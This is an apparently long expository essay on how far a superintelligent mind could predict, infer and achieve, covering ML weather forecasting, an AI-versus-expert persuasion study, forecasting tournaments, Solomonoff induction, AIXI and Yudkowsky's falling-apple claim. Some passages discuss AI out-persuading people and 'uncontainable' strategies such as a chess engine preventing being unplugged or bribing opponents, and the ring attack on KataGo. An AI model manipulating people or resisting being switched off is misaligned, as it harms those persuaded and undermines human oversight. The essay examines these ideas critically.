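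Lorenz gave a reason to expect a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, which is the strict meaning of the butterfly effect. In the formula for chaos, better measurements always extend the forecast, even if only slightly. But small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Suppose that halving the size of the smallest disturbance forecasters can measure adds four days to the forecast the first time, two days the second time, one day the third, and so on. Because each halving adds less time than the last, they will never gain more than eight days in total, however often they repeat it.

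Machine learning has already overturned one supposed limit on weather forecasting. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The old estimate was based on how long the whole atmosphere would take to repeat itself, so it limits forecasts that rely on such a repeat, but not necessarily other methods.

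Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. They started it from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 moments in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. Then they adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, but they cut the average error ten days ahead by 86%. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over a longer period, stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

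Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast, which would introduce errors in a model without those faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So some of the improvement came from correcting errors in the measurements, but much of it worked only in GraphCast.

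These models may also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow enormously within a day or two. Selz and Craig found that machine-learning models lack this burst of growth, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute to training data that leave out small, fast motions of the air. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the version with 1-hour steps, small errors grew in a way much closer to what physics predicts, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

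Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to reconstruct past weather from the present. That should be practically impossible, because errors grow very rapidly when the physics runs in reverse, yet one model succeeded up to 6.5 days back. They conclude that the models learn how small motions affect the weather on average without picking up the errors those motions cause.

Vonich and Hakim suggest another explanation, that small errors may have little effect on large weather systems in the real atmosphere too. If so, the true limit on useful forecasts could be well beyond two weeks. An earlier study found that reducing the measurement error tenfold would make forecasts for the middle latitudes useful for about 15 days, roughly six days longer than Pangu-Weather's forecasts are now. If 27.5 days is possible, the room for improvement is about 18 days. A forecast made without hindsight that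 stayed useful for more than 20 days would be much better evidence for the larger figure.

### A prediction about persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines will far surpass people, as they did in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. At many others, they think irreducible error is high and trained people are already close to the limit. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest.

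*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems or human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people in text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

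| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid for about eight hours of research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. Among the 275 people in the first two experiments, the most persuasive moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI was therefore superhuman at this task, at least compared with the people who took part.

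The AI's advantage came from volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached group. The AI outperformed people by doing more, as most of the differences between brains and computers would suggest, without clearly having better ideas. The advantage is still real, because a person at a keyboard can't write that much that quickly.

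The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with the AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again about political opinions after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

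None of this directly tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People usually lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and many are happy to give a few pence to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to earlier persuasion tests for this reason. It would be fairer to test whether AI is better than a skilled con artist at talking people out of their savings, but that would be unethical. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders and communicated only by text, so a friend or a salesman in the same room might do better than the debaters.

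The results are strong evidence against a broader claim, that trained people are close to the limit of what anyone can achieve by text. We might give a lead this large and consistent a 5% chance if that claim were true and a 75% chance if it were false. That likelihood ratio of 15 to 1 against the claim lowers a credence of 50% to about 6%. The results are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion against people's own interest, because a lead on these easier tasks would be less surprising if that prediction were true. If we give the lead a 30% chance if they are right and a 75% chance if they are wrong, the ratio is 2.5 to 1, and a credence of 50% in their prediction falls to about 29%. These probabilities are guesses, but the second update should clearly be much smaller than the first.

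### A prediction about forecasting

The other half of the prediction concerns geopolitical forecasting. In 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which entrants give probabilities for questions about current events. It beat every human entrant, so it was very unlikely to be a mediocre forecaster. But one tournament is weak evidence that it was better than the best human forecasters.

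High irreducible uncertainty also makes it hard to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose every question in a tournament is a coin toss, so the true chance is always 50%. One forecaster always says 50%, and another is always 10 percentage points off. The second forecaster's squared error is higher by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves the difference on each question by about 0.1 in either direction. The first forecaster has only about a 76% chance of being ahead after 50 questions, and it takes about 400 questions to raise this to 98%.

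We can roughly estimate how much the win should change our minds. Suppose ten people are equally good and well ahead of everyone else. If the AI was only as good as they were, it had a 1 in 11 chance of winning. If it was clearly better, its chance might still have been only 1 in 3 because of luck. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.7 to 1 against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which lowers a credence of 50% in it to about 21%. But there are several Cups a year and more than one AI system can enter, so an AI win somewhere was more likely than we assumed under either hypothesis. If that reduces the ratio to 2 to 1, the credence falls only to 33%.

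The tournament also differs from what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Only some of its questions are geopolitical, and Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking especially of teams of trained people with simple software. Metaculus also usually shows entrants the crowd's forecast, so a program can build on human judgement and improve it slightly. A better test would give an AI system and a team of superforecasters the same several hundred geopolitical questions and hide each side's answers from the other.

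## How much a mind could infer from little data

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim about how much a mind could learn without new experiments. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, and might even guess it from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

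Yudkowsky claims only that after three frames, general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, not that three frames would establish it. His reasons are that the laws of physics are not very complicated in absolute terms, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it.

In Yudkowsky's story, a civilisation full of Einsteins receives a message from flickering stars at one bit a second. The first picture, about 4.2 million bits, takes a month and a half to arrive. After ten years of study, two main theories of it survive, and the first 128 bits of the next picture rule one of them out. Yudkowsky wants to show how much clever people could infer from little data, but even in his story, ten years of study could not decide between the two theories without more data.

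### Ideal inference

Yudkowsky measures people against Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It has four steps:

1. Treat every hypothesis as a computer program that gives probabilities for the data.
2. Give each program a prior that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of 20 bits gets 1 part in 2^20, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin 20 times.
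3. Update these priors by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
4. Predict the next piece of data by averaging the programs' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.

Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once a second. A 10-bit program models each flash as a coin toss, and a 20-bit program repeats red, red, green. The coin-toss program starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour because it is 10 bits shorter. Each flash that fits the pattern was certain under the longer program and had a 50% chance under the shorter one, so it doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. The two programs are equally likely after 10 such flashes, and after 20 the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the pattern.

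This method can't do much worse than somebody who knew the true program from the start. To measure prediction loss, charge a reasoner log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it had given probability p. An event with a 50% chance then costs 1 bit, and one with a 25% chance costs 2. If the shortest version of the true program is K bits long, the average in step 4 includes it with a weight of about 2^−K. The average therefore gives the data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true program gives them, which means that

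total loss of the ideal reasoner ≤ total loss of the true program + about K bits.

The limit stays the same however long the data continue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related limit, for data with no randomness, on the total probability that the reasoner gives to wrong answers. Summed over infinitely many steps, this total is at most about 0.69 × K, or about 14 for the lamp's 20-bit pattern.

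The result guarantees good predictions, but not that the reasoner will find the right theory. If two theories predict the same data, the reasoner can predict perfectly without learning which one is true.

### An upper bound on intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action with AIXI, an idealised agent. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow from each possible course of action, and chooses the one with the highest expected total. It explores when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by exploring.

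Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The Legg–Hutter score of an agent is

score = sum over all environments μ of 2^−K(μ) × V(μ),

where μ is any environment that a computer could simulate, K(μ) is the length of its shortest program, and V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper end of the scale of machine intelligence because no agent can have a higher score. A specialist can still beat AIXI in a particular environment.

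The score depends heavily on simple environments. Suppose there are only two, with programs of 3 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and nothing in the complex one scores 0.113. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores 0.101.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object that they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. A partial answer is that there are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of any given length, so priors that add up to 1 must eventually get smaller as programs get longer. That doesn't justify halving the prior with each bit or show that our own world has a short program.

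The upper bound also omits most of what we would need to know about a real machine. No computer can calculate AIXI's choices or the Legg–Hutter score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the score. Testing every possible program is also impractical, even for short programs. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 possible programs of up to 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested 10^18 of them a second would need about 80,000 years, and each extra bit would double the time.

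The length of a program also depends on the programming language. General relativity, for example, would be a short program in a language with curved geometry built in. A program written in one language will run in another if we add an interpreter, which might take 500 bits. A difference of 500 bits hardly matters after billions of informative observations, but after three frames of video it could change the odds between two theories by a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150.

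The bound also doesn't show how close a physical machine could come to it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that a predictor can be nearly ideal on average and still do terribly in some environments. If its average loss is η bits above the ideal, its extra squared error in an environment of complexity K can be as large as roughly η × 2^K. With η at a thousandth of a bit and K at 20, that is about 1,000, while the ideal predictor's total error would be around 20 at most. For example, a predictor might guess blindly after one very rare opening sequence. This barely raises its average loss, but it ruins the predictions in an environment that always begins with that sequence.

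Averaged over all environments, weighted by their priors, the extra error is only about η. Li and Teng think this helps to explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations. It also means that being close to ideal on average isn't enough to give a machine the ideal reasoner's guarantee in our world. If our world takes thousands of bits to describe, 2^K is so large that the worst-case limit is useless.

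AIXI is a piece of mathematics, so it would exist whether real machines levelled off just above people or went far beyond them. Its existence is therefore not evidence for one outcome over the other.

### Counting the bits in a falling apple

A simple count of bits seems to support Yudkowsky's claim. A 640-by-480 webcam frame with 24 bits of colour per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million. Some defenders of the claim guess that the equations of general relativity would fit into 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. Yudkowsky says that an extra bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so it would take about 8,000 well-chosen bits to single out a program of that length. Three frames contain nearly 2,800 times that number.

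But this compares the theory with the size of the video file, when it should be compared with the amount of evidence the file contains. Yudkowsky himself also notes that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Most of the pixels record things like the colour of the apple's skin. A program that reproduces the frames must also describe the apple, the light and the camera, which could take far more bits than describing the laws of physics.

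It takes at least three frames to show acceleration, since two give a speed and the third shows whether it has changed. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen 2.2 cm by the third frame. An ideal reasoner could well notice that the apple is speeding up. But it would need to see a difference between the predictions of Einstein's theory and Newton's to favour Einstein's.

Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction to Newton's theory is about 0.7 parts in a billion. It changes the apple's position by about 1.4 nanometres over a fall of 2 metres. If the picture's 480 rows of pixels cover those 2 metres, each pixel is 4.2 mm high, about three million times the size of the correction. By the third frame, the correction is about 0.015 nanometres, which is smaller than an atom.

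The claim still fails if the reasoner averages many measurements. Suppose software can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel. Averaging n independent measurements divides the error by √n, so reducing it to 1.4 nanometres would take about 90 billion measurements, or about 94 years of video at 30 frames a second. Even then, averaging wouldn't remove the error from a slight lens distortion. The reasoner also doesn't know the local strength of gravity in advance, so it could mistake the correction for a slightly different pull.

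The likelihood ratio between Newton's and Einstein's theories from one such measurement is typically within a few millionths of 1, so only the prior can substantially favour either theory. If Einstein's theory needs a program 10 bits longer than Newton's, it is about a thousandth as probable as Newton's both before and after the measurement. If it needs 100 more bits, it is less than 10^-30 times as probable. Nobody knows the true difference in length, which also depends on the programming language.

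Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. This is trivially true of an ideal reasoner, because Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before it sees any data. A physical machine can examine only some of those theories. It might consider general relativity while exploring geometry for its own sake, but the apple would give it almost no reason to.

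### The argument over the apple

A commenter on the story, Will Pearson, asked for a proof of concept. In 2009 a LessWrong contributor suggested that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University had provided one. They gave a program measurements of the motion of simple mechanical systems, such as pendulums. The program searched possible equations and found quantities that stayed constant during the motion, as energy does. The contributor pointed out that no person can watch a complicated system for a few seconds and write down its law.

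But the same contributor conceded that Schmidt and Lipson had chosen systems that were easy to analyse and a form of equation that suited them. Yudkowsky agreed with another critic that the experiment did not support his claim, and called it mostly a rigged demonstration. The program also received a large stream of measurements. Its success is some evidence that machines can find laws faster than people, but we can infer little from it about how much data they need.

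In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple example in detail. He argues against the claim that a superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of some grass, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. He accepts that the machine would learn a great deal from the first few images. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the machine could work out that it was a solid three-dimensional object. After that, each frame adds less. The machine would learn very little from the 21st frame of a fall that it couldn't infer from the first 20.

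He also argues that falling apples look like evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and are half a metre apart, gravity would move each of them only about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller, but this doesn't affect his argument.) A slight breeze would move them much further. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and protection from draughts.

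Several explanations fit a video of falling apples equally well.

| Explanation | What it assumes outside the picture | Data that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Things speed up downwards at a constant rate | Nothing | Weaker gravity on a high mountain |
| The camera is in an accelerating spaceship | A spaceship with its engine on | A view out of the window |
| Masses attract each other, as Newton thought | A body about 6 × 10^25 times as heavy as the apple | Precise measurements of Mercury's orbit |
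| Mass curves space and time, as Einstein thought | The same heavy body | Starlight that passes the Sun without bending as predicted |

Under a prior that favours short programs, the first explanation could easily rank above both Newton's and Einstein's. The machine might also be watching a simulation. titotal discusses his pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

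One reply to him is that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind that knows the mathematics of curved space as well as we know ordinary geometry. That may be right, but it concerns the prior. A better argument, based on the data, is that objects of different weights fall together. Newton's theory has to assume, without explaining why, that an object's resistance to acceleration is exactly proportional to the pull of gravity on it. In Einstein's theory the result follows automatically, and he used it as a starting point. A machine that saw a heavy and a light object fall together would have a reason to look for a theory like his. But the first two explanations in the table also predict this, so the observation would not favour Einstein's theory over them.

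### When more thinking can replace more data

Some questions cannot be answered by collecting more of the same data. Economists who study statistical methods call these identification problems. Dominitz and Manski give an example from an American election poll in May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people the pollsters approached responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. If we know nothing about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would leave that range unchanged.

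To narrow the range, pollsters need either a different kind of data, such as a follow-up study of people who didn't respond, or an assumption about those people. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current kinds of AI will be better than people at choosing credible assumptions, though they allow that a future kind might be. They deliberately calculated their range without using anything we know from past elections. A superintelligence might narrow the range considerably by combining that knowledge with many other sources, but it would then be relying on data from outside the poll.

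When hypotheses make different predictions, better thinking can replace a lot of data. A mind that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation can reduce a billion to one in about 30 observations, while a mind that rules out only 1% each time needs about 2,060. The more efficient mind could reach an answer years earlier, especially if observations are slow or expensive. Nobody knows where people fall between these two rates, but Yudkowsky is probably right that we waste much of the evidence we have.

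The history of general relativity shows delays from both missing data and slow reasoning. Riemann described his geometry in 1854. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by an amount now put at 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. An experiment in 1887 gave strong evidence that the speed of light doesn't depend on the Earth's motion. Einstein completed his theory in 1915. Most of the useful clues were available by 1887, so a much better mind might have needed far less than the 28 years that followed. But before astronomers could measure Mercury's orbit so precisely, the same mind would have lacked the main observation that counted against Newton.

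A mind that thought of general relativity early could still have gained something. The theory predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a calculation from Newton's theory gives. A mind considering the theory would have known to photograph the stars around the Sun during an eclipse, as astronomers did in 1919.

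## Predicting results without predicting methods

We can sometimes predict that a much better mind will solve a hard problem, but we can't work out exactly how it will do so, because anyone who could would already have the solution.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty of predicting a smarter mind's actions when he tried to write a story about a mind greater than our own. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to found. Vingean uncertainty, which Yudkowsky named after Vinge, means being less confident that we can predict a sufficiently capable agent's exact actions, and more confident about their outcome.

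### Moves and outcomes in chess

A player who could predict every move Garry Kasparov would make could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves. A weak player can't do this, but can still predict that Kasparov will win.

In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some other grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, since in any position he would guess that both will play the move that looks best to him. The belief is still testable, because it predicts that a game between the two will end in a position where Kasparov has won, and a vast number of other final positions would refute it.

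In another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every chess position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each move. A computer then plays against him by picking moves at random with those probabilities. On each turn, he has the same expectations about the next move whether he is facing Kasparov or the computer, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the computer.

Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 5% chance on each turn that Kasparov will play a move that looks like a blunder, and a computer picks its moves at random using Yudkowsky's probabilities. Over 40 turns, the computer has an 87% chance of making at least one such move, and most of these moves will be real blunders. Kasparov makes such a move only when he has seen something that Yudkowsky hasn't. A surprising move is therefore bad for the opponent if Kasparov makes it and good if the computer does.

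Someone with unlimited computing power couldn't hold both expectations. The probabilities for every move in every position determine the probability of each result, so identical predictions about moves would imply identical predictions about who wins. No person can do that calculation. The belief that Kasparov will win comes from his record and from knowing he wants to win, and the guesses about individual moves don't include that knowledge.

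### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure how small a target an agent has hit. *Measuring Optimization Power* needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and a way of counting them. The formula is

optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved),

and the answer is in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the optimisation power is 2 bits. Achieving the best outcome would take 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result takes about 20.

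This lets us predict results without mentioning methods. If a task has a million possible outcomes and we expect an agent to exert 10 bits, we expect one of the best 977 outcomes, but we don't say which one or how the agent will reach it.

The number depends on what we count as possible. Suppose a commuter can choose between eight routes and takes the second fastest, which scores 2 bits. If we add 24 absurdly slow routes, the same choice is second out of 32 and scores 4 bits, although the commuter has done nothing differently. *How to measure optimisation power* similarly objects that a result "one in a million random tries" could match means little until somebody explains what a random try is. The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-fastest route scores the same whether it takes ten seconds or an hour longer than the fastest.

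Blind search can also produce bits, given enough tries. A million random tries have a 63% chance of finding at least one result in the top millionth, which is about 20 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of tries needed, so 40 bits would take about a trillion. A high score reached in very few tries is therefore better evidence of ability than the same score reached after a long search.

### Deferring to a better-informed mind

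We can treat a better mind's beliefs in the same way, adopting its conclusions without following its reasoning. The philosopher Haim Gaifman formalised this in a 1988 paper on higher-order probabilities. A person treats someone as an expert on a claim A if, for every number x,

P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x.

Someone who gives rain a 50% chance, and then learns that a forecaster they defer to gives it 80%, should switch to 80%.

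By conservation of expected evidence, someone who would adopt whatever credence a superintelligence reached should already hold the probability-weighted average of the credences it might reach. If they are now 40% confident that ageing is curable, they might expect a 40% chance that the superintelligence will settle on 94% and a 60% chance that it will settle on 4%. They can't expect it to be almost certain that ageing is curable, because then they should be almost certain already. So imagining what a superintelligence would conclude adds no evidence about ageing.

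Gaifman's rule fails when experts doubt their own expertise, as Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues explain in "Deference Done Better" (2021). Suppose either Ann or Ben is the better forecaster, and we want to defer to whichever one it is. Ann is 70% confident that she is the better forecaster, while Ben is only 20% confident that she is. If we learn that the better forecaster is 70% confident that Ann is better, that forecaster must be Ann. We should then be certain that Ann is better, but the rule requires us to be only 70% confident.

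Dorst and colleagues replace it with a weaker rule. If we learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, our own estimate should be at least that number. In the example, 100% is at least 70%, so the conflict disappears. They prove that we follow this rule exactly when we would rather base any decision on the expert's opinions than on our own.

Predicting an agent's results without predicting its methods requires a lot of trust in the agent, and being superhuman isn't enough to justify that trust. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as "efficient" relative to us if we can never predict a real error it will make. A superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if we could tell that its estimate would be 10% too high, it should be able to use the same reasoning to correct the estimate.

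A modern chess program is close to efficient relative to an ordinary player, because any move that looks like a mistake to that player is probably a good one. Arbital doesn't claim the program is efficient relative to the best human players, who may sometimes find a better move. The ring attack on KataGo is a clearer exception, because anyone who knows the attack can predict a gross error by a Go program that beats every human in ordinary play.

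### What the prediction requires

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The table compares a case where we have this kind of knowledge with one where we don't.

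| What the prediction needs | A chess engine playing a person | A superintelligence trying to cure ageing |
|---|---|---|
| A known goal | Checkmate | Whatever goal it actually has |
| A fixed set of allowed moves | The rules of chess | Nobody can list the possible treatments |
| Independent evidence that the agent is better | Many games and a rating | No record on this task |
| A result within reach | Engines beat people regularly | Nobody knows whether a cure is possible |

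Evidence of ability has to be independent of the result we are trying to predict. If we say that an engine will win because it is the better player, but our only reason for calling it better is that we expect it to win, we haven't supported the prediction. The Elo calculation avoids this circular reasoning because it uses past games.

The evidence also has to come from conditions similar to those we are making predictions about. Even with a thermostat, which isn't intelligent, we can predict tonight's temperature in a room without predicting when the heating will come on. But if somebody removes the front door in January, the heating may run all night and still not keep the room at 20 degrees. We can't tell from the thermostat's record on ordinary nights how warm the room will be without the door.

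We can sometimes draw conclusions about an agent without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, we find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and that the builders were highly intelligent, without knowing what the machine was for. Energy is useful for so many goals that we might also predict a capable agent would collect it. Such reasoning helps less with predicting a particular achievement, since an agent that could cure ageing might use its energy for something else.

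Even an agent with the right goal can succeed only if success is possible, so

P(success) = P(some available method works) × P(the agent finds and uses one, if one works).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cure for ageing is possible and, if it is, a 20% chance that human scientists would find it within 20 years. Their overall chance of success is 10%. A mind certain to find any possible cure in that time would have a 50% chance. Greater ability can raise the chance of finding a possible cure to 100%, but it can't change whether a cure is possible.

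### When nobody can list the options

The first factor is especially hard to estimate when we don't know what methods are available. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or sharply predict what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable for a novice within the game, but easy to contain cognitively in the wider world, where the novice knows that it won't knock the board over.

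People can contain even a perfect player at noughts and crosses, because they also know how to play it perfectly. *Rich domain* places the game at one end of a spectrum, with chess and Go further along and the human brain, the internet and the real world at the other end. It defines a domain as rich if we can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily show from its known rules that a goal is out of reach.

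A game with exact rules can become rich when it is played in the real world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win at chess that the rules leave out, such as bribing or drugging the opponent, or switching pieces while they look away. Such options can help either player. A person losing to a chess engine could unplug it, and the engine's rating doesn't measure how well it would prevent that.

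Some strategies are hard to recognise as effective even when somebody describes them. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the 10th century trying to predict how people in the 20th would cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't suggest an air conditioner, or expect one to work even if they saw the exact blueprint, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity drives a motor. People in the 20th century were no different biologically, so their advantage came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains.

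The air conditioning example suggests that a superintelligence would have more options than we can list, but it doesn't show which goals those options would reach. We also remember air conditioning because it worked, and people have wanted many other things for a thousand years that nobody has yet found a way to do. Some connections we don't know about may be useless. Arbital notes that a pebble thrown on Earth affects the Moon through gravity, but that nobody could plausibly use this to control anything.

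The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats the unpredictability of AI as one of several impossibility results. He relates it to Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever produce a given output. The theorem doesn't rule out predictions about particular programs, such as the prediction that a chess engine will beat a beginner.

### The objection that "it would find a way" predicts nothing

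A person who thinks a superintelligence could do almost anything can answer every practical difficulty by saying that it would find a way. If it succeeds by an unexpected route, that seems to confirm the claim. If it fails, they can say that perhaps it didn't want to succeed or is waiting for a better moment. Every outcome counts in favour of the claim, which is the same fault as in the reasoning of the witch trials Spee described.

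Bayes' rule shows that such excuses protect a claim from failed predictions but also reduce the support it gains from successful ones. Suppose somebody predicts that a particular machine will cure a disease within ten years. They give this a 90% chance if they are right about the machine's abilities and a 30% chance if they are wrong. If they start from even odds that they are right, success would raise their credence to 75% and failure would lower it to 12.5%. Now suppose they add that a machine with those abilities might well choose not to cure the disease, which lowers the first chance from 90% to 40%. Failure would then lower their credence only to 46%, but success would raise it only to 57%.

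The objection is therefore right about claims with no stated goal, deadline or limit on methods. "Kasparov will win this game" has all three, so a loss or a draw would refute it.

A defender can also reply that even a mind with unknown methods has to obey known constraints. *strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. We know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand the physics behind them, so we can be confident that no mind could do it. The fact that no other civilisation has reached us is weaker evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible. If such travel were possible, their absence would be even harder to explain.

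These constraints usually exclude a method more firmly than a result. Chemistry can't turn lead into gold, but nuclear physics allows it. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei had turned some of them into gold, about 29 trillionths of a gram over four years. A critic of alchemy would have been right to rule out chemical methods but wrong to rule out every method. A prediction that no one could make enough gold to be worth selling would still be correct for CERN's method.

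How much we can infer from a constraint depends on how many methods it covers. The speed of light limits every known way of sending a signal, so it rules out getting a reply from a star ten light years away in under 20 years. Our failure to find a drug that stops ageing rules out very little, because people have tried only a tiny share of possible drugs and a cure might not be a drug.

### What people have learned from superhuman play

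Board games can test whether people understand superhuman methods after seeing them. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised the commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and went on to win the game. The weaker player can sometimes surprise the stronger one with a good move too. AlphaGo gave Lee's move 78 in the fourth game about the same chance, and Lee won that game, his only win of the five.

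Professional Go players studied the games of superhuman programs and got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it improved after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before.

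Some of this improvement may come from memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for ideas that were missing from human games, and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four scored higher on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

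The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so practice may explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues had also kept only ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. The results therefore suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but they don't show how many of the rest are beyond us.

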